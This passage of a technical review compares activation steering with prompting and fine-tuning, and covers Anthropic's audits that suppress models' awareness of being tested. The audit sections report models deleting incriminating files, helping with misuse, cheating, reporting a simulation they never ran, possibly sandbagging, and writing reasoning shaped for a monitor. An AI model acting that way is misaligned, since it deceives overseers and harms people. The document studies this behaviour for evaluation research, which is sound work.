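Prompts can similarly be converted into weight changes. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that, in one transformer block, changing the weights and bias can exactly reproduce the effect of an instruction in the prompt. The required change differs from token to token. For the bias, the average of the required changes is the single vector with the smallest total squared distance from them, which gives a mathematical reason for averaging over contrasting examples.

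The accuracy lost to averaging depends on the task. Mazzawi and colleagues computed such vectors, with matching weight changes, for Gemma 3 1B. The edited model scored 100% on multiplying lists of numbers without any instruction, the same as the original model with the instruction. On naming a country's capital, the edited model scored 48% without the instruction, while the original scored 79% with it.

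### The Astra edit

In November 2026, the question of what separates a weight edit from steering reached a much wider audience. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient-based training. The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new way to optimise networks, in which a language model reasons about weights and rewrites them.

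The next day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra had written Python programs for this task, not just looked at raw weights. Barry (2026) then went through the edit step by step in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of sound reasoning and a version of it that loops. It then computed a mean-difference vector u for looping from the small model's activations on these texts.

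Astra then edited the final feed-forward matrix in layers 15 and 19. The first version removed u from everything those two matrices write, which is the edit W → (I − uuᵀ)W derived above. Accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 33%. Subtracting three times the component along u gave 48%, while a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version scored 55%. It subtracts six times the component, so a column that wrote 1 unit along u now writes −5, but it changes only the 64 columns of each matrix that wrote the most u on looping text.

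The change to each matrix is u·wᵀ for some w, which is both a rank-one weight update and steering along u at a strength that depends on the input. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that it should be called steering, noting that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem and that Astra followed a standard recipe from the steering literature. Both names fit the algebra, but the edit counts as steering because Astra found the direction by contrasting activations instead of following the gradient of a loss. A repeat of the mathematics task in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also produced a rank-one edit, with one vector to read the activation and another to write the response.

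Conversely, ordinary training can produce something close to a steering vector. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients in the same small model, using correct answers the model had written itself. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 15% to 43%. Of the tuned weights, 64% belonged to four channels whose activations barely change from token to token. Because their inputs are nearly constant, these weights act like bias terms, which Qwen3.5 lacks.

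To check this, Syed trained only those four channels, calculated the constant vectors that the new weights should add, and added those vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the steered model scored 45.8%, the edited model 42.7%, and the original 11.5%. The steered model finished its reasoning somewhat less often than the edited one. The remaining weights in the 1,398-weight edit also mattered, but Syed did not test whether they also act as a constant vector.

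### The same reach, but a different model

Some conclude from equivalences like these that steering is another training method with different inductive biases, meaning that it tends to settle on different solutions when several fit the data equally well. This would largely support Ryan Greenblatt's doubt that steering could do anything fine-tuning couldn't, since anyone free to edit a model's bias terms can reproduce the effect of adding a fixed vector at every token. The view of steering as a training method fits trained steering vectors especially well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) starts a vector at zero and trains it with a standard reinforcement learning pipeline while the rest of the model stays frozen.

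The choice of method still matters, because methods that fit the same training data can behave differently on other inputs. Suppose a module with one input and one output computes wx + b, and in the training data x is always 1 and the output should be 2 higher than it is. Steering adds 2 to b. A LoRA adds 2 to w. Gradient descent on both numbers adds 1 to each, because their gradients are equal at x = 1. All three fit the data perfectly, but at x = 3 steering raises the output by 2, the LoRA by 6, and training both by 4. At x = −1, steering still raises it by 2, the LoRA lowers it by 2, and training both leaves it unchanged. The data contains no information about which of these the developer wanted. Alignment data is often similarly narrow, because developers can only check a model's behaviour in a limited range of situations.

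The two repairs of the small Qwen model were meant to fix the same fault in the same weights, but they differ about as much as this example would suggest. Astra's edit works in layers 15 and 19, Syed's mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the directions they write are nearly at right angles. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, under the sampling settings Takehi and colleagues used, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%. Syed's edit makes the model stop early, often before it has the right answer, whereas Astra's lets it reason at length, so it often runs out of tokens. Adding a larger gradient-trained edit at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%, more than either achieved alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because Astra worked from four pairs of texts and much trial and error, while Syed had thousands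 of worked answers.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, from a project at the alignment research training programme MATS, holds the data more nearly constant. The researchers have a model answer simple questions under instructions to show a trait or its opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, then subtract one set of weight changes from the other. This gives them a direction in weight space, which they add to or subtract from the model's weights. They found that this often carried over to new situations better than activation steering did.

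Supporters of steering can also use the inductive-bias argument. If a fixed vector and a full fine-tune reach different solutions, a developer has reason to try both, and Turner's finding that a vector still changed Llama 2's written answers after fine-tuning on the same questions is what one would expect. The equivalence is a bigger problem for their claim that steering is safer because it leaves the weights untouched, since adding a fixed vector gives the same model as changing a bias, which is one of the weights. A fixed vector does carry limited risk, because it can only make the same addition at every token, whatever the text. That limit weakens as steering methods add trained strengths, several layers and input-dependent directions, which also bring their accuracy close to that of fine-tuning.

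### What saving the change into the weights loses

The equivalence holds for a vector that acts on every token of every request. A bias can't reproduce a vector that acts only on the last token of the prompt, or only after the user's message ends, because a bias is the same at every position. Saving the change into a bias also removes control over individual requests, because the edited weights apply to every user.

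That control gives steering an advantage over a full fine-tune but not over a LoRA kept separate from the model. The multiplier in Xu and colleagues' formula applies to both weight changes and vectors, so an operator can also scale a LoRA differently for each request.

Weight changes can reproduce some kinds of conditional steering. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) keeps each steering direction fixed and trains a small gate that sets the strength from the current activation. The gate multiplies the activation by a vector and adds a constant, so its effect has the same form as a rank-one weight update plus a change of bias. A fixed addition to a single weight matrix cannot reproduce a rule such as "steer only if a classifier flags the request", because that rule depends on a yes-or-no judgement about the whole text. To get the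 same behaviour from fine-tuning, a developer would have to train the model to make the judgement itself and then check that it had learned the intended condition. With a separate classifier, the developer can inspect the condition, log each time it is met and change the threshold without retraining the model.

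## The case that steering is a tool for understanding and auditing models

Researchers can use steering as an experiment. They add a vector that changes one quantity inside the model, keep the prompt and weights the same, and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If they plan to remove the vector soon afterward, they have little reason to care whether a weight change could have the same effect.

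### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 scenarios in which it could do something harmful. A probe measures how strongly the model's activations represent a suspicion that the scenario is a test. The model misbehaves in one of the 50 scenarios with the highest readings and in nine of the other 50.

The auditor can't tell from the readings alone whether suspicion made the model behave well. The scenarios that look most like tests might also contain the crudest temptations, which the model would have refused anyway. Or, if the probe read the whole transcript, the model may have refused first and then remarked that this looked like a test, and the remark may have produced the high reading.

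Steering can distinguish between these explanations because they predict different results. The auditor reruns all 100 scenarios with the suspicion direction subtracted. If suspicion explains the whole difference between the groups, the model should now misbehave in about nine of the first 50 scenarios instead of one, for a total of about 18. If it explains none of the difference, the total should stay near 10.

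A rise to 18 still wouldn't be conclusive. Any strong push can damage a model, which may then misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Auditors therefore repeat the experiment with control vectors, which push equally hard in directions unrelated to the hypothesis. Controls don't help if the suspicion vector also represents something else, such as caution about harm, and researchers are often unsure what a direction represents. The experiment also shows only what happens when someone forces the reading down. The auditor still has to measure the reading in ordinary use to learn whether it varies enough to matter.

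### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The main use of such experiments is auditing models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer's report on its tests of the model, gives a detailed example. Anthropic knew of no earlier pre-release audit that had examined a frontier model's internals.

The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 remarked increasingly often during training that a scenario looked like a test, and Anthropic had observed that models rarely do harm after saying so. Some of the model's good scores might therefore depend on its having recognized the test. Setting aside the transcripts with such remarks would miss any case where the model recognized the test without mentioning it, so Anthropic used steering to look for the effect of unspoken awareness as well.

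The team chose 14 directions to suppress. Four were sparse autoencoder features that were more active on misalignment tests in the final model than in an early version. Their labels were fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. Six more features concerned themes such as fantasy, dreams and living in a simulation. The other four directions each came from a single pair of short texts. In one pair, labelled Testing vs. Conversation, one text states that the assistant is being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other states that it is talking to a user. The team subtracted these directions at every token, choosing strengths by trial and error to get a visible effect without garbling the output.

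| Test | Stated awareness, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypots are invented situations in which the model, working as an agent, could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests much less often. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions either stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5%.

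As a control, the team suppressed ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength. Stated awareness fell by less and the model took no misaligned actions, so the result isn't just an effect of strong steering in any direction. The control is a better comparison for the autoencoder features than for the directions from pairs of texts, because Anthropic didn't scale those directions to a standard length. The effect on research sabotage is also too small to be sure of. If three of 50 steered runs and none of 50 unsteered runs were misaligned, chance alone would put all three in the steered group about 12% of the time.

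In one honeypot, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been passing proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance window lets the assistant delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused emphatically and didn't mention a test. With the Testing vs. Conversation direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic took this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning that usually comes before such an act, so steering may just have made it think less carefully.

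Longer tests, in which another model plays out a scenario over many turns, gave similar results. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of misbehaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. In one case the steered model kept maximising a mine's output after learning that the runoff had poisoned people downstream. Mostly, though, the steered model followed harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue goals of its own.

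Anthropic then examined whether the features matter without steering. It took ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Natural variation in these features therefore explains little of the variation in behaviour from one run to the next.

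Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors. Even under the most effective suppression, Sonnet 4.5 took misaligned actions less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so on about 11% of the honeypots. The comparison is not exact, because Sonnet 4 ran without steering and might have done worse with its own awareness suppressed. However, the suppression of Sonnet 4.5 may have been incomplete, in which case its true rate of misaligned actions would be higher.

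### How complete the suppression is

A steered model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them, because steering along a direction can change what the model says more than what it represents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 checks this directly with an activation oracle, which describes in words what a model's activations represent. In a contrived blackmail scenario, the team applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Steering nearly eliminated stated awareness. It also reduced unspoken awareness substantially, but the rate remained fairly high.

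Some of what remained may be measurement error. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 1% of tokens, independently of one another, about 40% of responses would count as aware. Still, the result makes the rest of the audit less reassuring for Anthropic. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the team suppressed. But at least in the blackmail test, the model may still have recognised the test when it behaved well.

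The team compared four directions with controls built the same way from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Only Testing vs. Conversation clearly increased misbehaviour, and only in the longer multi-turn audits. Steered this way, the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it and with harmful standing instructions from a developer. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour rose above unsteered Claude Opus 4.5's but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's.

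Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case it would do the same with real users, and the vector would have removed a safeguard that is still present in deployment. The second explanation could also apply to Sonnet 4.5, because its feature for fake or suspicious content also makes the model more likely to write words such as "fraud".

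Researchers can check the method on a model whose deployment behaviour they already know. Hua and colleagues trained models to act differently in tests than in deployment, then steered them to show their deployment behaviour on prompts that looked like tests. Anthropic used their prompts to build two of its four directions for Opus 4.6, but those two had much smaller effects than Testing vs. Conversation. Steering that works on a model trained to test it evidently won't always have a strong effect on a commercial model.

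Steering can also test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If Opus 4.6 were deliberately underperforming on biology questions because it recognised a test, suppressing that recognition should raise its score. On two sets of biology questions, suppressing either test recognition or refusal made no significant difference to the score.

Anthropic continued this work with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer recounts in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company looked for unspoken awareness in the model's activations, then studied the effect of suppressing it. Written reasoning had become a less reliable guide. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong overview, Anthropic had accidentally penalised the content of Mythos's and Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning during training, which may have taught them to produce reasoning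 that looks good to a monitor.

### The return to reading activations

Anthropic has since relied more on reading activations than on changing them. The model internals section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes no steering. The team instead used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. An investigator built on Claude searched transcripts for places where these explanations differed from what the model had written.

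This approach can reveal things nobody thought to look for, whereas steering requires a researcher to choose a direction first. In one long simulated conversation, the model gave sensible support to a user who had become dependent on it, but the explanations repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although no one had mentioned grading. In a coding session, the model reported the result of a simulation it had never run, and the explanations described the result as invented. But these explanations don't show how the model would have behaved with different activations.

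In Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model scored readings of this kind from 1 to 10, giving 6 or more when they connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the audited model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In November, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

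The objection seems right, because the judge interprets readings from a single run and doesn't compare them with a run with lower awareness. The "concrete choice" might be a refusal to delete evidence, or just an added caveat. Even the direction of the effect is unclear. In Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model internally treated a scenario as a test and behaved well, and others where it treated the scenario as fake and took an unauthorised action. If awareness caused the behaviour in both, tests would make the model look better than it is in the first case and worse in the second.

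Researchers can also estimate the effect of test awareness without steering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed remarks about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such remarks from another transcript.

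peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed only the prompt. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a single environment, but anyone who can send the model a prompt can repeat the experiment, while steering requires access to the model's internals.

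Lowering awareness by these means is harder than raising it. Insisting to a model that a scenario is real might make it more suspicious, and deleting remarks from its reasoning may leave unspoken awareness in place. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk suggests this remaining awareness as one reason removing the remarks had only a partial effect. Steering can act on unspoken awareness without adding text for the model to react to.

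### Whether an audit is alignment work

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 without any of these vectors, which had only made it behave worse. The experiment gave reason to trust the test scores less, because suppressing one direction can raise the rate of bad behavior on the honeypots from 0% to 9%. Anthropic took the results as a strong argument for more realistic tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the alignment assessment as one of its grounds for judging that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A steering experiment can strengthen or weaken that argument, and so affect whether a developer releases a model or what safeguards it adds. But the experiment does not change the model, so an audit is not in itself an alignment intervention.

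Defenders of auditing can reply that developers align a model through repeated rounds of training and testing. If a test result leads developers to change the next round of training or hold back a release, the test has helped produce the behaviour they wanted.

Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, gives this reply some support. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the honeypots. For Opus 4.5, it stopped training on such scenarios and removed parts of the process that had accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, so counting those mentions would have shown no improvement. But suppressing its awareness directions had little effect on misaligned behaviour, which suggests that its good behaviour depended less on recognising a test than Sonnet 4.5's did.

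However, the two models differ in other ways, and incomplete suppression could also explain the small effect. Sonnet 4.5's frequent remarks about tests had also already given Anthropic a reason to change the training, without any steering. Under this reply, steering also has a smaller role than Turner and other early supporters hoped. It is one tool alongside benchmarks and adversarial testing, and it has to reveal something that a simpler experiment, such as adding a line to the prompt, would not.

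## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks

The Llama 2 experiments did not settle whether steering does anything that a good prompt or fine-tuning would not. Later studies compared the methods more carefully, and steering mostly did worse than its early supporters had hoped.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each method should get the same data and a similar amount of tuning. If researchers compute a steering vector from 300 pairs of answers, they should train the fine-tuned model on those pairs and be able to include them as examples in the prompt. If they try dozens of layers and strengths for the vector but spend only a minute writing the prompt, the results will mostly reflect that difference in effort.

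Choosing the steering strength on the test questions inflates steering's measured performance. Suppose a researcher tries 14 strengths that work equally well, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 14 scores will be about 0.17 too high on average. Choosing the strength on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this bias.

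The test should also score text that the model writes freely, because a vector that makes the letter A more likely may not change a written answer. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) lists this as the first property of a sound evaluation and criticizes earlier work for lacking it. Its own method only partly meets this standard, because it compares the likelihoods of given texts with and without steering. Stronger steering usually produces more of the trait, so the test also has to score the answer's other qualities.

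### The Gemini experiments

In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja of Google DeepMind published results on models far more capable than Llama 2. They wanted to make the models' answers more factual. Mean-difference vectors had worked on Gemini 1.0 but did not seem to work on Gemini 1.5, so they trained a vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They trained it so that adding it would make the correct option more likely and an incorrect one less likely, and subtracting it would do the reverse. For comparison, they trained a LoRA on the same questions and, as a prompting baseline, put all 256 questions with their answers before each new question.

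On Gemini 1.5v1, the first version of Gemini 1.5, the steering vector raised accuracy by 16 points and the LoRA by 17.8. Examples in the prompt raised it by only 4.2 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. Combining the vector and the LoRA raised it by 19 points, but the improvement over the LoRA alone was smaller than the standard error.

A single training step on one question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. When the model wrote free-form answers, another Gemini model chose the steered version's answer over the unsteered one's in 56.6% of comparisons. An internal client at Google strongly preferred a steered model to one with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. But when the model reasoned in writing before choosing an option, the vector helped only slightly on TruthfulQA and lowered scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

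After Google updated the model to 1.5v2, the vector worked as well as before, adding 17.6 points to reach 92.6%. But putting the 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95%, and the LoRA gave at least 95%. The vector had lost its 12-point lead over prompting, although the 2.4-point gap is only six or seven questions, too few to prove that the vector was worse.

Most of the other promising results also disappeared. Adding the vector to the LoRA no longer helped. Training on a single question no longer gave a significant gain, while a LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples. Steering made free-form answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind. The internal client tried a new vector made for the new model and now strongly preferred the system prompt. In their post-mortem, Turner and Kurzeja concluded that 1.5v1 had been unusually poor at learning from examples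 in its prompt, which partly explains why steering had looked good by comparison.

One of the early successes was the result of a labelling error. The vector seemed to improve scores on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise invented answers, in one case from 25% to 56%. The error had swapped the right and wrong answers to every question, so if each question had two possible answers, the score actually fell from 75% to 44%.

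TruthfulQA was also a poor test in its multiple-choice format. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the benchmark's creators, explains that they designed the questions for free-form answers and wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another. If several wrong options mean the same thing, a model that sees all the options can do well by choosing the odd one out.

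The unmodified Gemini scored below that decision tree, so all three methods may have improved its score partly by teaching it the pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how well each method learns from 256 examples than about honesty. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project, and Turner called the result "largely negative" and wrote that Ryan Greenblatt, who was sceptical, had predicted it better than Turner himself had.

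### AxBench

The Gemini work covered one behaviour, while *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on hundreds of concepts in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wu, Arora and colleagues steered at two layers in each model, using 500 concepts per layer from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The task is to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept in. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for help with a program, a good answer gives that help and mentions the bridge.

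For each concept, the trained methods had 72 answers that contained it and, where they could use them, 72 that did not. For the prompting baseline, another language model read the description of the concept and wrote a suitable instruction. GPT-4o mini then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

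3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. A model therefore can't do well by writing about nothing but the bridge, or by ignoring it.

Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept. They chose the best one on five instructions and scored it on five others. The average scores were:

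| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

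ReFT-r1 is a vector that Wu, Arora and colleagues trained both to steer towards a concept and to detect it. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it could equally count as steering, because it freezes the weights and learns a change to the activations of some prompt tokens. LoReFT came second, ahead of LoRA and full fine-tuning, so a steering method ranked second if LoReFT counts as steering. Prompting came first on average, and its lead was much larger on the 9B model than on the 2B model.

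The simplest and most popular kinds of steering scored poorly. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' low scores partly to poor feature labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept didn't help. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Arad and colleagues in which better feature selection raised the score on the 9B model to 0.546, nearly three times the original score but about half of prompting's.

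The ranking was very different for detecting a concept in a text. Mean-difference vectors came first, averaging 0.942 on a measure of how often a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it. Asking a language model scored 0.929, and autoencoder features scored 0.695. A direction that detects a concept very well can therefore be poor at producing it, which fits the view of these vectors as research instruments. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a milder trade-off of the same kind. Its trained shift of the activations steered almost as well as a LoRA, but raising the learning rate improved the shift's steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 and lowered its detection score from 0.607 to 0.571.

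### How far later methods closed the gap

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains steering vectors on preferences between answers. The trained methods in the original benchmark had mostly learned to imitate answers containing the concept. RePS compares an answer that contains the concept with one that doesn't. Training favours the first when the vector is active and the second when the vector's direction is removed, and it gives extra weight to answers that the unmodified model is unlikely to produce.

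The new vector reached 82 or 83% of prompting's score on three models: 0.892 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B, 1.230 against 1.486 on the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights, and 1.269 against 1.547 on the Gemma 3 model with 27 billion. The vector benefited from a careful search for good settings, with 72 training runs for each method on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the Gemma 3 models.

The LoRAs had the same number of runs as the steering vectors, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons between steering and fine-tuning. With the RePS objective, LoRA scored higher on the 2B model, but the vector scored higher on the 9B model and on the 27B model, where the scores were 1.269 and 0.982. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search might have improved the LoRAs.

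They also tested the training method from the Gemini project, which scored only 0.217 on the 9B model. They suspect that the method keeps the steered model too close to the original, which would write nothing like a programming answer that mentions a bridge. That explanation doesn't account for the Gemini result, where the vector improved accuracy by 17.6 points and lost its lead only because the alternatives improved more.

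In 2026, several steering methods outperformed prompting on AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured a prompt's effect by running the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. To reproduce the prompt's effect, they trained a direction for each layer, along with a gate that sets its strength. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) moves further from the fixed vector by using a network called FLAS, which takes a description of the concept and shifts the activations in several steps.

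| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

FLAS also beat prompting on concepts it had not seen in training, though only narrowly on the 9B model (1.113 to 1.091). Heyman and Vandeputte's method led on the 2B model, but its responses were noticeably less relevant. It also depends on prompting, because it learns to reproduce the effect of an instruction that already works. It is therefore less useful for behaviour that no prompt can produce, where Turner and other early supporters had expected steering to help most.

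On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues scored 1.102 with a vector that acts on only four tokens of the prompt, compared with 1.060 for prompting. But the benchmark's instructions are short. When they steered towards a concept while the model solved arithmetic problems, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, prompting scored higher than every vector on all three models they tried. Prompting also reduced arithmetic accuracy less. Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of the problems unmodified, 88.6% when prompted towards the concept, about 67% with the four-token vectors and less than 9% with vectors applied at every token.

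The ranking of the methods can also depend on the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting beat its steering method on AxBench but did worse than it on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), personality and emotion, across three models.

A developer can combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether models follow instructions about format, such as how many sections to write. Their best steering method for each model beat the written instruction on two of four models and lost on the other two. Using both worked better than the instruction alone on all four. Adding a single-layer version of their method to the instruction raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3, from 66.8% to 83.2% on Gemma-2-2B, from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100.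 These results support adding steering to other methods more strongly than anything in the Gemini or Llama 2 experiments does.

### SteerScope

AxBench measures damage only through relevance and fluency. A vector might leave both intact and still make the model worse at mathematics or easier to misuse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SteerScope, which applies 15 measures to 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models. One measure covers how well the answer expresses the concept, and eleven cover side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training). The other three cover performance in other languages and dependence on training data.

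Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by expressing each as a share of its possible range and taking the average, so a composite of 0.10 means that the 11 measures fell by an average of 10% of their ranges. They ran each adjustable method at many strengths and plotted the composite against concept expression. No steering method on either model expressed concepts better than prompting without also causing more side effects. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised concept expression on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite of 0.12.

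Equal weights are arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt on everything that matters to them. Some developers may also accept more side effects to express a concept more strongly than the prompt does.

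The detailed results show that fine-tuning has the same problem. This table gives the gain in concept expression and the loss of relevance to the user's instruction, both out of 2, for English prompts:

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
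| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

On the 2B model, LoRA reduced relevance almost three times as much as the model-written prompt did, and full fine-tuning six times as much. The difference persisted in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, where relevance fell by 0.20 with the prompt, 0.47 with LoRA and 0.69 with full fine-tuning. On the 9B model, the best steering method reduced relevance about as much as LoRA but expressed the concept far more strongly. These results favour good prompts over both steering and fine-tuning. They give a developer who has ruled out prompting no general reason to prefer fine-tuning to steering.

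The choice of prompt strongly affects how steering compares with prompting. The fixed prompt instructs the model to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. On the 9B model, it reduced relevance by 0.51 points, more than twice the reduction from the best steering method. Researchers who had used only this prompt could have reported that steering clearly outperformed prompting.

Part of the loss in the trained methods probably comes from their training data. Yang and colleagues used AxBench's template, under which answers should relate to the concept even if that makes them somewhat less coherent. A model trained on such answers will learn to go off topic. The LoRA and the full fine-tune also ran at a single strength, while the strength for each adjustable steering method could be chosen from 5 to 14 options.

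SteerScope also independently tested the two methods that had overtaken prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte's method still had a better AxBench-style score than prompting on both models. FLAS did not, gaining 0.85 on the 9B model against 1.03 for prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte's method lost its lead on the 9B model when it had 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, gaining 0.91 against 1.06 for prompting. Mean-difference vectors kept a larger share of their effect with fewer examples, as supporters of steering would expect, but their effect was much smaller to begin with.

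### Model size, layer and task

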